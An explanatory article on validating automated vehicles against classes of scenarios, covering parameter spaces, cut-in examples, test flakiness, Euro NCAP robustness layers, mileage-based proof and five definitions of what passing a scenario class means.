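# Why autonomous systems are validated on classes of scenarios rather than on single tests

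## Scenarios, parameters and scenario classes

Scenario-based validation checks whether an automated system, most often a self-driving vehicle, is safe enough to put into service. Engineers describe the types of situation the system will meet, such as a car cutting in ahead. They set ranges for the speeds and distances in each type, then test the system on situations picked from those ranges. A type of situation together with its ranges is called a scenario class. The class matters more than any single test because no two cut-ins on a real road have quite the same speeds and gaps.

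Scenario-based testing began as a way to avoid the high cost of test driving. Manufacturers show that driver assistance systems are safe by driving many test kilometres on proving grounds and public roads. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, called this uneconomic for higher levels of automation and proposed deliberately varying the operating situations instead. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, set the threshold at SAE Level 3, where the system does all the driving while it is switched on, because the required test distance becomes too large from that level upward.

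Much of the groundwork came from PEGASUS, a research project funded by the German economics ministry, and from the ENABLE-S3 project. In these projects, the company VIRES promoted OpenSCENARIO, a machine-readable language for traffic scenarios, which later went to the standards body ASAM. Approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets European rules for fully automated vehicles, now relies heavily on traffic scenarios.

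### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

A scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, everything that moves, the relations between these things, and what each participant knows about its own state. Ulbrich and colleagues established this definition in 2015, and the safety standard ISO 21448 has since adopted it. Nobody has the complete scene on a real road, because every sensor and every witness misses something. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) points out that only a simulated world can supply one.

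In engineering, a scenario starts from an initial scene and continues for some length of time. European law defines it more loosely, as "a sequence or combination of situations" used to assess safety requirements. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that no definition is correct in general and that the choice should depend on the intended use. For safety assessment, a scenario therefore describes something the vehicle may have to cope with.

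The situations an autonomous system may face depend on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, includes speed range, weather, time of day, traffic and infrastructure among these conditions. It allows the systems to run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text also capped their speed at 60 km/h, but the limit is now 130 km/h. The European definition of an ODD is much the same, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left it unchanged while rewording some neighbouring definitions. An ODD contains only conditions, such as rain on a motorway at night, so an event such as a van changing lanes in that rain belongs to a scenario instead.

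A scenario becomes a test case when it is given a pass criterion, such as "no collision" or a minimum permitted gap. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires more documentation than this. According to Menzel and colleagues, it requires an identifier, a reference to the thing under verification, the preconditions, the environmental conditions, the input data over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations. The scenario must provide the input data without contradictions. The automated system that receives this input is the system under test, and the vehicle it drives is the ego vehicle.

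### Words, ranges and values

Scenarios are used for three purposes that require incompatible kinds of description. Safety experts looking for hazards at the start of a project think and argue in ordinary language. Engineers writing technical requirements need measurable quantities and the ranges over which the system has to work. A simulator needs one exact number for every quantity to run a test and repeat it later. Menzel and colleagues concluded that no single notation could serve all three purposes, and they defined three levels of description.

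A functional scenario is a description in words. Their example is a car that follows a truck around a curve on a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, which are measurable quantities such as lane width or speed, and gives each parameter a range. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. The table shows their example at all three levels, with invented figures.

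| Level | The same situation |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. |
| Logical | Lane width 3.5 to 3.75 m; curve radius 600 to 900 m; car 0 to 50 m along the lane; truck 20 to 150 m along the lane; truck further along than car. |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.6 m; curve radius 700 m; car at 30 m; truck at 80 m. |

Whoever translates the first row into the second, word by word, decides which properties of the world will vary in the tests and which will not appear at all. "Curve" becomes a radius, and "follows" becomes an inequality because the truck has to be further along the lane than the car. "Truck" could also become dimensions, weight and engine power, which Menzel and colleagues mention but leave out to keep the example small.

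The second row is a scenario class, and "logical scenario" is the driving literature's name for it. In the notation of Neurohr and colleagues from 2020, a logical scenario L has a list of parameters α₁, …, αₙ, and each parameter αᵢ has a range Vᵢ of real numbers. Multiplying the ranges together gives a space of n dimensions:

V_L = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

A concrete scenario is one point v in that space. The parameter space of a class is V_L or, if the class has further conditions, the part of V_L that satisfies them. A class with even one continuous parameter has infinitely many members. A laboratory can run only concrete scenarios, and only finitely many of them.

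Terminology varies between groups. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses "scenario category" for a qualitative description that covers many quantitative scenarios. A category contains no numbers, so it is closer to the functional level than to the logical one, and one category may overlap or contain another. A fourth level is the abstract scenario, for which ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of the OpenSCENARIO standard, gives the example of an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle. An abstract scenario reads like a functional one, but it consists of formal constraints, and software searches for roads, vehicles and manoeuvres that satisfy them. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) prove that abstract scenarios can in theory express more than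 logical ones, but doubt that the difference matters in practice. Logical scenarios are easier to draw tests from, since generating thousands of concrete scenarios from a set of ranges usually takes seconds.

### What a class holds besides ranges

Parameter ranges alone do not distinguish common situations from rare ones. Menzel and colleagues therefore allow a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each parameter, which records how often each value occurs in real traffic. They also allow correlations between parameters. For example, lane width is correlated with curve radius, so a class that samples the two independently will include roads that nobody builds.

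The third optional ingredient is a constraint, a condition that rules out some combinations of values. For example, an overtaking vehicle has to be faster than the one it overtakes. By themselves, the ranges in the table above would allow a car at 50 m and a truck at 20 m, with the truck following the car.

Such contradictions are easy to write by accident. In ASAM's sample code for a logical scenario, a car drives for 24 seconds. It starts at 0 to 20 km/h and ends at 40 to 80 km/h, and it travels from a point 25 to 60 m along the road to a point 150 to 350 m along. Each range looks reasonable on its own, but the longest trip, 325 m in 24 seconds, requires an average speed of almost 49 km/h. A car that starts from rest and finishes at 40 km/h can reach that average only by exceeding 40 km/h and then braking. ASAM warns that a logical scenario may include combinations of values that break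 physical laws or take the car past the end of the road.

All three ingredients are optional, and practitioners have been slow to adopt the last, relations between parameter ranges. According to Neurohr and colleagues (2025), these relations went unrecognised in practice, so the XML version of OpenSCENARIO has no standard way to write them. Anyone who draws values independently from such a file has to filter out the impossible combinations separately, or the results will include passes and failures in situations that could never occur.

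### A cut-in class as an illustration

Consider an invented class. The system under test drives at 60 km/h. In the next lane is a car that is 10 to 40 km/h slower and 5 to 45 m ahead, measured from the ego vehicle's front end to the other car's rear end. It moves sideways into the ego vehicle's lane at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. The class has three parameters, and its parameter space is a box:

[10, 40] km/h × [5, 45] m × [0.5, 1.5] m/s

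These parameters are simplified from those used in United Nations Regulation 157 to describe a cut-in: the initial speeds of the two vehicles, the lengthwise and sideways distances between them, and the other car's sideways speed. Under the regulation, road friction, curvature and lighting may also be included. The invented class keeps these three constant, along with the sideways distance, so a result from a dry, straight road in daylight would not show how a system performs in rain or on bends. The ranges here are round numbers, whereas a real class would take its ranges from traffic data, regulations or expert judgement.

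One concrete scenario from this class has the other car 20 km/h slower, 20 m ahead and drifting over at 1 m/s. How dangerous is it? The usual first measure is time to collision, the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. The European Commission defines it for the simple lengthwise case as distance divided by relative speed:

TTC = d / Δv

Here d is 20 m and Δv is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, so d/Δv is 3.6 seconds. Across the invented class, this ranges from 0.45 seconds (5 m ahead, 40 km/h slower) to 16.2 seconds (45 m ahead, 10 km/h slower).

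Time to collision combines distance and relative speed into one number, so it loses some information about how difficult a scenario is. A car 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 10 km/h slower gives a time to collision of 3.6 seconds, and so does a car 40 m ahead and 40 km/h slower. To match the other car's speed before touching it, the ego vehicle must decelerate steadily at Δv²/2d or more, where Δv is the speed difference and d is the distance between the cars. That is about 0.39 m/s² in the first case, which passengers would hardly notice, and about 1.54 m/s² in the second, four times as much.

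The formula omits lateral speed, although that speed governs how much warning the system gets. Each metre of sideways movement takes two seconds at the slow end of the range and two thirds of a second at the fast end. The formula also treats the other car as already in the lane. In the 0.45-second corner of the box, the slower car moves at most 0.68 m sideways before the ego vehicle's front end draws level with its rear, so depending on how far apart the two started, the contact may be side to side or may not happen at all. The European definition accounts for this by including the vehicles' paths in the calculation. The formula also assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, as does the crash-avoidance protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety. In a real cut-in the other driver may brake just after merging, and then the impact comes sooner than the index indicates.

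Some combinations of parameter values within a scenario class may lead to a collision that even a skilled driver could not avoid. Regulators use reference driver models, which simulate competent drivers, to decide which collisions a system has to avoid.

### Starting conditions or the whole course of events

The definition of a concrete scenario requires a value for each parameter, but Neurohr and colleagues noticed in 2025 that this is ambiguous. The values might fix only how the situation starts, or they might fix the entire sequence of scenes, with every vehicle's position at every moment until the end. Neurohr and colleagues assume that Menzel and colleagues meant the first, since the purpose was testing, and they use OpenSCENARIO's terms to distinguish the two.

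An attribute-level concrete scenario exists before the test. It sets the starting scene and leaves what happens next to whatever drives the vehicles. A trajectory-level concrete scenario is a complete history, such as a simulator logs after a run. Formally, it is a function C that assigns a scene C(t) to every time t. A complete history is useless as a test instruction because it would also prescribe the ego vehicle's movements, leaving the system under test nothing to decide.

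On an empty road the distinction would hardly matter. In traffic it does, because the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle and it responds to them. Take the invented cut-in again, at 20 km/h slower, 20 m ahead and 1 m/s sideways, and suppose the other car needs one second to reach the lane line. A system that holds 60 km/h has about 14.4 m of gap left at that moment. A system that starts braking at 3 m/s² at the first sign of movement has about 15.9 m. Both faced the same concrete scenario, yet by the time the cut-in became serious they were in different situations, and the more cautious one had made its own test easier. (That is no flaw in the test. Anticipation is part of good driving.)

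The other driver may also react to the ego vehicle by staying in her lane, speeding up, or hesitating halfway across. A tester can prevent this by scripting her path and leaving only the ego vehicle free to react. This makes runs repeatable and easy to compare, but the scripted car will keep merging into a vehicle that any human driver would have seen. The tester can instead use a behaviour model that lets her react, but the result then depends on the model as well as on the three numbers.

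Neurohr and colleagues build this dependence into their definition. They define a logical scenario as a mapping from a parameter space X to concrete scenarios. It leads to complete histories only after someone has fixed a set of deterministic models for the actors, in which a given state has exactly one future. Their smallest example is a vehicle whose position at time t is x·t, with x anywhere from 1 to 3. Choosing x = 2 yields only the history 2t. With a person in place of that rule, or a sensor whose noise changes from run to run, the same point in the parameter space can produce a safe pass in one run and a near miss in another. A test result therefore applies to a point together with the models used in the run, including the software version of the system under test.

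The same dependence makes it hard to identify the class a recorded drive belongs to. In the toy example, the history 2t clearly came from x = 2. In real traffic, the model governing the other driver's behavior is unknown, and recovering the parameters can become as hard as solving a non-linear partial differential equation. Neurohr and colleagues rate logical scenarios as unsuitable for this task and prefer abstract ones, which a program can check directly against a recording.

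## Why one passed test says little about the range around it

Suppose a system passes one test from the invented cut-in class, with the other car 20 km/h slower, 20 m ahead and moving sideways at 1 m/s. An engineer who concludes that the system can handle cut-ins in general assumes that real cut-ins resemble this one, that the system responds similarly to similar cut-ins, that nobody fitted the system to the test, and that a second run would end like the first. There is evidence against each assumption.

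### Real encounters miss the tested values

If every combination in the invented class is equally likely, and a real cut-in counts as a match when it comes within 1 km/h, 1 m and 0.05 m/s of the tested values, then the matching share is 2/30 × 2/40 × 0.1/1, or one cut-in in 3,000. Real cut-ins are not evenly distributed across the class, so the true share would be different, but every further parameter makes it smaller.

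Crash records show a similar spread. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined reconstructions of 471 German crashes in which a car going straight hit a pedestrian crossing the road. (AEB is autonomous emergency braking, which brakes when the driver does not.) When the pedestrian came from the right, the cars averaged 37.4 km/h two seconds before impact, with a standard deviation of 14.4 km/h. If those speeds follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 23 and 52 km/h, and only about one in twenty is within 1 km/h of 40, a typical test speed.

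The surroundings vary as well. In a larger German sample of 1,017 such crashes, 41% involved a potential obstruction and 28% happened at night or in twilight. Among 79 fatal crashes of this type in Sweden, 57% happened at night or in twilight. Petersson and colleagues describe the conditions in today's physical rating tests as "greatly simplified and idealized".

More tests narrow the gaps between tested points but never close them, so whoever approves a system has to infer its behavior at untested points from its results at tested ones.

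### Nearby values can give very different results

A car that passes one test can fail a nearly identical one, because a small change in stopping distance can cross the threshold between stopping in time and colliding. If an obstacle is 10 m away, a car that needs 9.9 m to stop will miss it, while one that needs 10.1 m will hit it. The software adds other thresholds, because it has to decide whether an object is there and whether to brake for it.

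*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) includes tests that changed only the pedestrian's clothing. Engineers drove four recent car models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing at a right angle. At night, with the dummy in standard clothing, the cars avoided 60% of impacts overall. The engineers then dressed the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective outfit that road workers wear. By day, the outfit did no harm and sometimes improved detection. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

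So the same small change moved results in opposite directions on different cars, and no one could have predicted which way from tests in ordinary clothes. But testing four models at a single speed cannot show how common such reversals are.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reports Euro NCAP's own research into a wider set of changes. Four unnamed vehicles each faced either a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car. Testers added speed bumps, traffic cones or a parked car, put the pedestrian in a dark dress, turned the target car by 45, 135 or 180 degrees, and made the approaching vehicle weave by about 0.2 m. Some systems that scored high in the standard test intervened far less well after one of these changes, and small variations in the target's angle or the layout of the scene had disproportionately large effects on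 certain vehicles. Changes to the target's speed, heading or starting position tended to reduce performance more than changes to what the sensors detected.

In the same research, though, most systems coped with moderately wider ranges of speed and position until the situation left them much less time to react, and lane-keeping systems were generally stable. A pass therefore often holds for nearby values. But the exceptions differ from vehicle to vehicle, and the passed test does not show where they are. Palao and colleagues call this early work exploratory and qualitative, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

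### Makers can tune a system to a fixed test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions test. The test followed a fixed, public laboratory cycle, so the software could identify it from signals such as vehicle speed, steering wheel position and running time. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

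A fixed test can mislead even without fraud. If an engineer repeatedly adjusts a braking threshold, reruns the published tests, and keeps the setting that scores best, the score eventually reflects performance under the tested conditions better than performance under the conditions between them.

Until the 2026 protocols, Euro NCAP made it fairly easy to optimise a system for its tests. The test with a braking car in front used one combination of speeds and one impact location, meaning the place across the car's front where the target would strike. It used two following distances and two braking rates for the car ahead, which gave four test cases. According to Palao and colleagues, evidence from the protocol's development confirmed that makers can optimise a system for such a narrow set without making it perform as well in other cases. They do not quantify how often this happens.

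### The same test can end differently twice

A simulated test should give the same result every time, since the computer repeats the same calculation. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin checked this in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, using two widely used open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. In CARLA, they ran 220 scenarios ten times each with the same driving software and counted the safety violations in each run, such as collisions or running red lights. They classed a scenario as flaky, the software term for a test with unstable results, if the counts differed between runs.

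In CARLA, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of those produced at least three different outcomes. Not all of the flaky scenarios switched between pass and fail, since a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others also counts as flaky.

One of the flakiest scenarios, a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, had six different outcomes in ten runs, even though the written scenario was the same each time. In one run, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle before cutting in, and the severe collision that followed ended the drive. In another, the other car stayed behind, the two touched at a lower relative speed, and the ego vehicle recovered and finished the route.

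In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs of the same test differed within the first three sensor readings, and the differences grew as the vehicles reacted to one another.

MetaDrive did much better, with only 3 flaky scenarios out of 1,000. Osikowicz and colleagues used different driving software and simpler traffic with MetaDrive, so the figures can't be used to rank the two simulators. They do show that some non-repeatable results come from defects that better tools can remove. On a test track or a public road, some variation in grip, light and sensor noise will always remain.

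A system that collides in three out of ten runs of the same concrete scenario has a 70% chance of passing a single run. Repeating the test raises the chance of seeing a failure, but slowly. A system that fails one run in ten still has about a 35% chance of passing all ten runs.

### How Euro NCAP varies its tests

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has tested wider ranges of parameters such as speed and impact location, split into a Standard Range and a more demanding Extended Range. The test with a braking car in front now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact locations. Euro NCAP has also added robustness layers, which are controlled changes to an otherwise standard test.

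Decision and Control layers vary the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading, or replace the steering robot and speed control with normal human driving. Perception layers vary factors that affect sensing, including the target's type and appearance, rain or fog, darkness, glare, clutter and obstructions. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets exact values, and the table gives some of them for a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

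| Layer | Example | Main evidence for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed | The pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h | Maker's prediction, with random track tests |
| Starting position | The pedestrian starts 3 m from the middle of the car's path instead of 4 m | Maker's prediction, with random track tests |
| Clutter | A street light pole 23 cm thick stands 1 to 1.5 m before the pedestrian's path | Maker's own data; Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |
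| Obstruction | Two parked vehicles that hide the pedestrian swap places | Maker's own data; Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |
| Headlamp glare | A stopped oncoming car has its low beams on at night | Maker's own data; Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |

Some small changes have large effects on timing. In one test, the ego vehicle drifts over the lane line at 0.3 m/s towards an oncoming car, and the two are closing at 140 km/h. In the standard version, the impact would come 2.75 seconds after the ego vehicle crosses the line. If the oncoming car is 0.25 m closer to the ego vehicle's lane, the time falls to 1.94 seconds.

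For the Decision and Control layers, the maker first predicts how the car will perform. The laboratory then picks one layer at random for each scenario and applies it in randomly chosen tests from the Standard Range. The car has to do at least as well as predicted for the closest standard test. If it does worse, it loses the layer for that scenario, and the laboratory runs the remaining tests without it.

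The layers have a modest effect on the score. In frontal and lane departure collisions, about 80% of the points are for the Standard Range, 10% for the Extended Range and 10% for the layers. A car must also earn at least half of a scenario's Standard Range points before any layer counts, so a maker cannot use the layers to make up for poor basic performance. Low-speed collisions have wider ranges but no layers yet; Euro NCAP plans to add them in 2029.

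Random selection makes it harder to tune a car to a single point, because nobody outside the laboratory knows which variation will be tested. But the list of variations is public, so a maker could work through it item by item. Another weakness is that the perception layers rest mainly on the makers' own data, and Palao and colleagues concede that this part of the programme is not fully independent. For 2029 and later, Euro NCAP wants makers to declare the ranges in which their systems work, and it wants to assess performance across those ranges. That would bring consumer ratings close to testing scenario classes.

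### Testing only the hardest point

Because varying the tests is laborious, testing only the most difficult combination could seem enough. A car that can handle the smallest gap and the largest speed difference should be able to handle anything easier.

Under one condition this is correct. Let m(v) be the safety margin at point v, a number measuring how far the run stayed from failure. Suppose the margin never grows when any parameter moves towards its hard end. If h is the corner of the box where every parameter is at its hard end, then

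m(h) ≤ m(v) for every v in the class,

and a pass at h guarantees a pass everywhere, apart from the problem of unstable results. The whole argument depends on difficulty rising steadily with every parameter.

The invented cut-in class does not meet that condition. Suppose the other car is 40 km/h slower than the ego vehicle and moves sideways at 1 m/s. It has 2 m to cover before it is in the ego vehicle's path, so it gets there after two seconds. Both cars are 4.5 m long, and the other driver does not react. System A holds 60 km/h until the other car is in its path, then brakes. System B brakes at 6 m/s² from the first sideways movement. The table shows the results at three starting distances.

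| Other car starts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | Has already passed, with about 8 m to spare | Is still alongside after two seconds: side collision |
| 25 m ahead | Has 2.8 m left and would need to brake at 22 m/s²: rear-end collision | Has matched the other car's speed with 14.7 m left |
| 45 m ahead | Has 22.8 m left and needs only 2.7 m/s² | Has matched the other car's speed with 34.7 m left |

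System A is safe at the shortest distance but cannot avoid a collision at the middle one, because 22 m/s² is more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. An engineer who tested only the two ends of the range would find no fault. For System B, the shortest distance is dangerous because braking keeps the ego vehicle beside a car that is moving into it. The hardest point therefore depends on the system, and nobody can choose it reliably before knowing how the system behaves.

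The hardest case was also difficult to predict with a real sensor in AAA's night tests. A tester looking for the hardest clothing to detect would probably have chosen something dark, but it was the reflective outfit that kept at least one car from detecting the pedestrian. The combination expected to be worst can also be so severe that no driver could avoid the crash, and a failure then reveals little about the system.

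### Counting road miles instead

A more radical objection is that testers should let the cars drive on ordinary roads and compare their death rate with that of human drivers, instead of choosing situations to test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would have to go. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet has the same death rate r, and deaths occur independently of one another, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is below the human one, a deathless record has to be so long that a fleet no better than human drivers would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

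e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. A fleet of several thousand could do it in months, but the cars would have to drive on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe. If there is one death, the same reasoning raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the cars and the roads stay the same throughout. After a significant software update, the earlier miles are evidence only about the previous version of the system.

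Even so, mileage shows how often harm occurs in real use, with common and rare situations in their true proportions, which a set of passed tests doesn't show. It also includes situations that nobody thought to write down. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein note in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024) that argument alone can expose inconsistencies in a catalogue of scenarios, but finding unforeseen scenarios requires outside data.

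Total mileage hides how failures are distributed across scenarios. A fleet might always cause a death in one particular kind of cut-in, which it meets on average once every 500 million miles, and never cause one otherwise. It would have a 58% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Its long-run rate of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles would also be far below the human rate, so it would be correct to judge the fleet safer than human drivers on average, even though it would fail every time that cut-in occurred. Testing the right class of scenarios could find the fault in an afternoon, provided someone had thought of that class.

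Scenario tests also have a problem of scale. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converts the distance a mileage-based proof requires into an equivalent number of scenarios and compares it with the number engineers could feasibly simulate. Under its assumptions, the required number was about ten times the feasible one.

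## What it means to pass a scenario class

The same system can pass a scenario class under one definition of passing and fail it under another. If a manufacturer reports that its system passed the cut-in class, it could mean that no cut-in within the stated ranges would make the system crash, or only that the system did not crash in the cut-ins somebody tried. Under definitions between these extremes, a crash does not count against the system if nobody could have avoided it, if it is rare enough, or if a comparable driver would crash at least as often.

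### Five definitions of a pass

Let V be the parameter space of the class and F the failure region, the part of V in which the system breaks the pass criterion. Assume for now that a given point always produces the same result. Let A be the set of preventable scenarios, in which a reference driver model avoids the collision. B is the failure region of a benchmark, which may be the same driver model or something else, such as the previous software version. T is the finite set of points that engineers have tested. The exposure distribution p gives the frequency of each parameter combination in real operation, so the probability that a real encounter from the class ends in failure is

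P(F) = ∫_F p(v) dv

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total pass | F = ∅ | The system fails nowhere in the parameter space. |
| Preventable pass | F ∩ A = ∅ | The system never fails where the reference driver would have avoided the collision. |
| Risk pass | P(F) ≤ ε | The probability of failure in real operation is no higher than a limit ε. |
| Benchmark pass | P(F) ≤ P(B) | Over the whole class, the system fails no more often than the benchmark. |
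| Tested pass | F ∩ T = ∅ | The system did not fail at any tested point. |

If results vary from run to run, a failure probability f(v) at each point v replaces the failure region. P(F) then becomes ∫ f(v) p(v) dv, and a total pass requires f(v) = 0 everywhere.

The standard ISO 34502 lets developers use two of these definitions, separately or together. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) quotes the standard's example of each. The example of a risk pass limits hazardous behaviour to less than once in a given number of hours. The example of a preventable pass requires the system to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

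A total pass implies the other four, because an empty failure region contains no preventable scenarios or tested points and has probability zero, but none of the four implies a total pass. Even P(F) = 0 is not enough, since the system may fail at combinations that have zero probability under the exposure distribution.

If the benchmark is the reference driver and failure means a collision, a preventable pass implies a benchmark pass. The system then fails only in scenarios where the driver also fails, so its failure set F lies inside the driver's failure set B, and P(F) ≤ P(B) under any exposure distribution. A benchmark pass does not imply a preventable pass, because a system can crash where the driver would not and offset this by avoiding crashes the driver would have. A preventable pass implies a risk pass only if unpreventable crashes are rare enough to keep P(F) within ε. A risk pass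 requires P(F) ≤ ε and a benchmark pass requires P(F) ≤ P(B), so passing under the lower limit implies passing under the higher one.

Passing at a tested point does not imply passing at any other point. A system could fail everywhere in V except at the points in T. It would pass every test, but a finite set of points has probability zero under a continuous exposure distribution, so it would fail in practically every real encounter. Nobody would build such a system on purpose, but the definition allows it. Spreading the tests out does not rule out failures elsewhere. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes for Automated Driving*, developed functions that score how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another. A high score makes large untested areas less likely, but the system may still fail between the tested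 points.

To get from T to the rest of V, an engineer has to assume something about the untested points. Suppose the safety margin m changes by at most K per unit of distance in the parameter space, once the parameters have a common scale. If every point v is within distance r of some tested point t, then

m(v) ≥ m(t) − K·r

and if every tested margin is greater than K·r, the system has a total pass. Neurohr and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that scenario-based testing often assumes such smoothness, but they doubted that it holds for machine-learned perception. K is also unknown, and a finite set of test results cannot establish it. Other ways to bridge the gap are random selection of the test points, which supports a claim about P(F) at a stated confidence level, and formal proof.

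### One system, five verdicts

Consider an invented system that avoids every collision in the invented cut-in class except when the other car is 33 to 37 km/h slower and 28 to 32 m ahead. In that pocket, it always hits the other car, whatever the sideways speed. Since the class runs from 10 to 40 km/h and from 5 to 45 m, the pocket fills

4/30 × 4/40 ≈ 1.3%

of the parameter space. It may be far rarer in traffic, since few drivers pull out in front of a vehicle that is closing at 35 km/h. Assume that 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins from the class falls inside it.

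Assume also that the reference driver starts braking one second after the first sideways movement, at up to 6 m/s². In the hardest case in the pocket, closing at 37 km/h from 28 m away, the driver has 17.7 m left when braking starts and needs about 3 m/s² to match the other car's speed. Every crash in the pocket is therefore preventable. Finally, assume that this driver crashes in 5 of every 10,000 real cut-ins, always because the gap was too short for the driver to react in time.

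A risk pass also needs a limit. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, calculate it by dividing the tolerable rate of failures, λ, by the exposure e, the rate at which a vehicle meets the situation:

ε = λ / e

If the regulator tolerates one crash per 100,000 hours from this class, and such a cut-in happens once every 20 hours, then ε = 0.00001 / 0.05 = 0.0002, or 2 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins.

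| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total pass | Fails | The system crashes throughout the pocket. |
| Preventable pass | Fails | The reference driver avoids all of these crashes. |
| Risk pass | Passes | It crashes in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins, and the limit is 2. |
| Benchmark pass | Passes | It crashes in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins, and the reference driver in 5. |
| Tested pass | Depends on the tests | Steps of 10 km/h and 10 m, from 10 km/h and 5 m, miss the pocket. Steps of 5 km/h and 5 m hit it once. |

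Whether the system meets the risk limit depends on the traffic as well as the software. On busier roads, where such a cut-in happens every five hours, the limit ε falls to 0.5 in 10,000 and the same software fails. An engineer without traffic data might treat all combinations as equally likely, and would then estimate P(F) at 1.3%, about 67 times the original limit.

At a single sideways speed, the finer set of tests has 63 combinations of speed and gap, and the system passes 62 of them, a success rate of 98.4%. Neurohr and colleagues wrote that a simple success ratio can be adequate for comfort functions but might be a poor choice for safety goals. In this example, the one failed test comes from a region in which the system always crashes, and the region can't be detected from the ratio.

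### What counts as failure in a single run

The failure region depends on what counts as failing a single run. Approval would involve too many runs for people to review, so a computer has to judge them, but it cannot directly apply a legal standard such as "careful and competent" driving. Myers and Saigol worked on this problem for MUSICC, a British project that built a prototype scenario database for approving automated vehicles. More than 50 organisations in 12 countries tried the database, though in 2020 Myers and Saigol knew of no real approval test that had used it.

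Myers and Saigol want a system never to cause a collision, to allow for other people's unreasonable behaviour, to obey traffic rules, to leave reasonable safety margins, and to be considerate. They turn these aims into two kinds of rule. If the system breaks a prescriptive rule even once in a single run, the whole system fails. A risk-based rule gives each run a severity level, for example from ISO 26262's scale, which runs from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injuries. A run may therefore go badly even if it breaks no prescriptive rule. The evaluator has to combine the severity levels from many runs before they can decide whether the system passes.

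They need both kinds because a good driver sometimes has to choose the lesser harm, such as following too closely for a moment to avoid a crash. *UN Regulation No. 157* has a similar mixture. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts the regulation's specific following distances, which a tester can check in each run, with its general ban on causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, which has no strict metric.

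In the MUSICC framework, the choice of rule often depends on how the other road users behave. If they all behave reasonably, any collision is a prescriptive failure. If one of them does not, a collision only adds to the severity scores. The verdict on the invented pocket therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to change lanes 30 m ahead of a vehicle that is closing at 35 km/h. If it is, a single crash in the pocket fails the system; otherwise, the system may pass because such crashes are rare. Myers and Saigol do not settle the detailed rules needed to make that judgement.

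The simplest criterion, collision or no collision, treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike. If an update made a hypothetical system brake in the scenarios where it crashes, so that it hit the other car at 5 km/h instead of 35, the failure region would stay the same although the injuries would be far less serious. A severity score would reflect the improvement, but calculating one in simulation requires a model that predicts injuries from the circumstances of the impact.

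If the criterion is a safety margin, a run fails when m(v) falls below a threshold c. Raising c can only enlarge the failure region, so a system with a total pass at a strict threshold also has one at a looser threshold. This doesn't hold for a benchmark pass, because raising c enlarges the benchmark's failure region too. A larger failure region is easier to find, and Myers and Saigol suggest counting reduced safety margins where serious crashes are too rare to measure. They rely on a common principle in workplace safety, that the rates of minor and major accidents rise and fall together. This works if the margin shrinks gradually towards the pocket of failures. If the system instead loses track of the other car at exactly 33 km/h, runs at 32 km/h will show a comfortable margin and give no warning of the failure.

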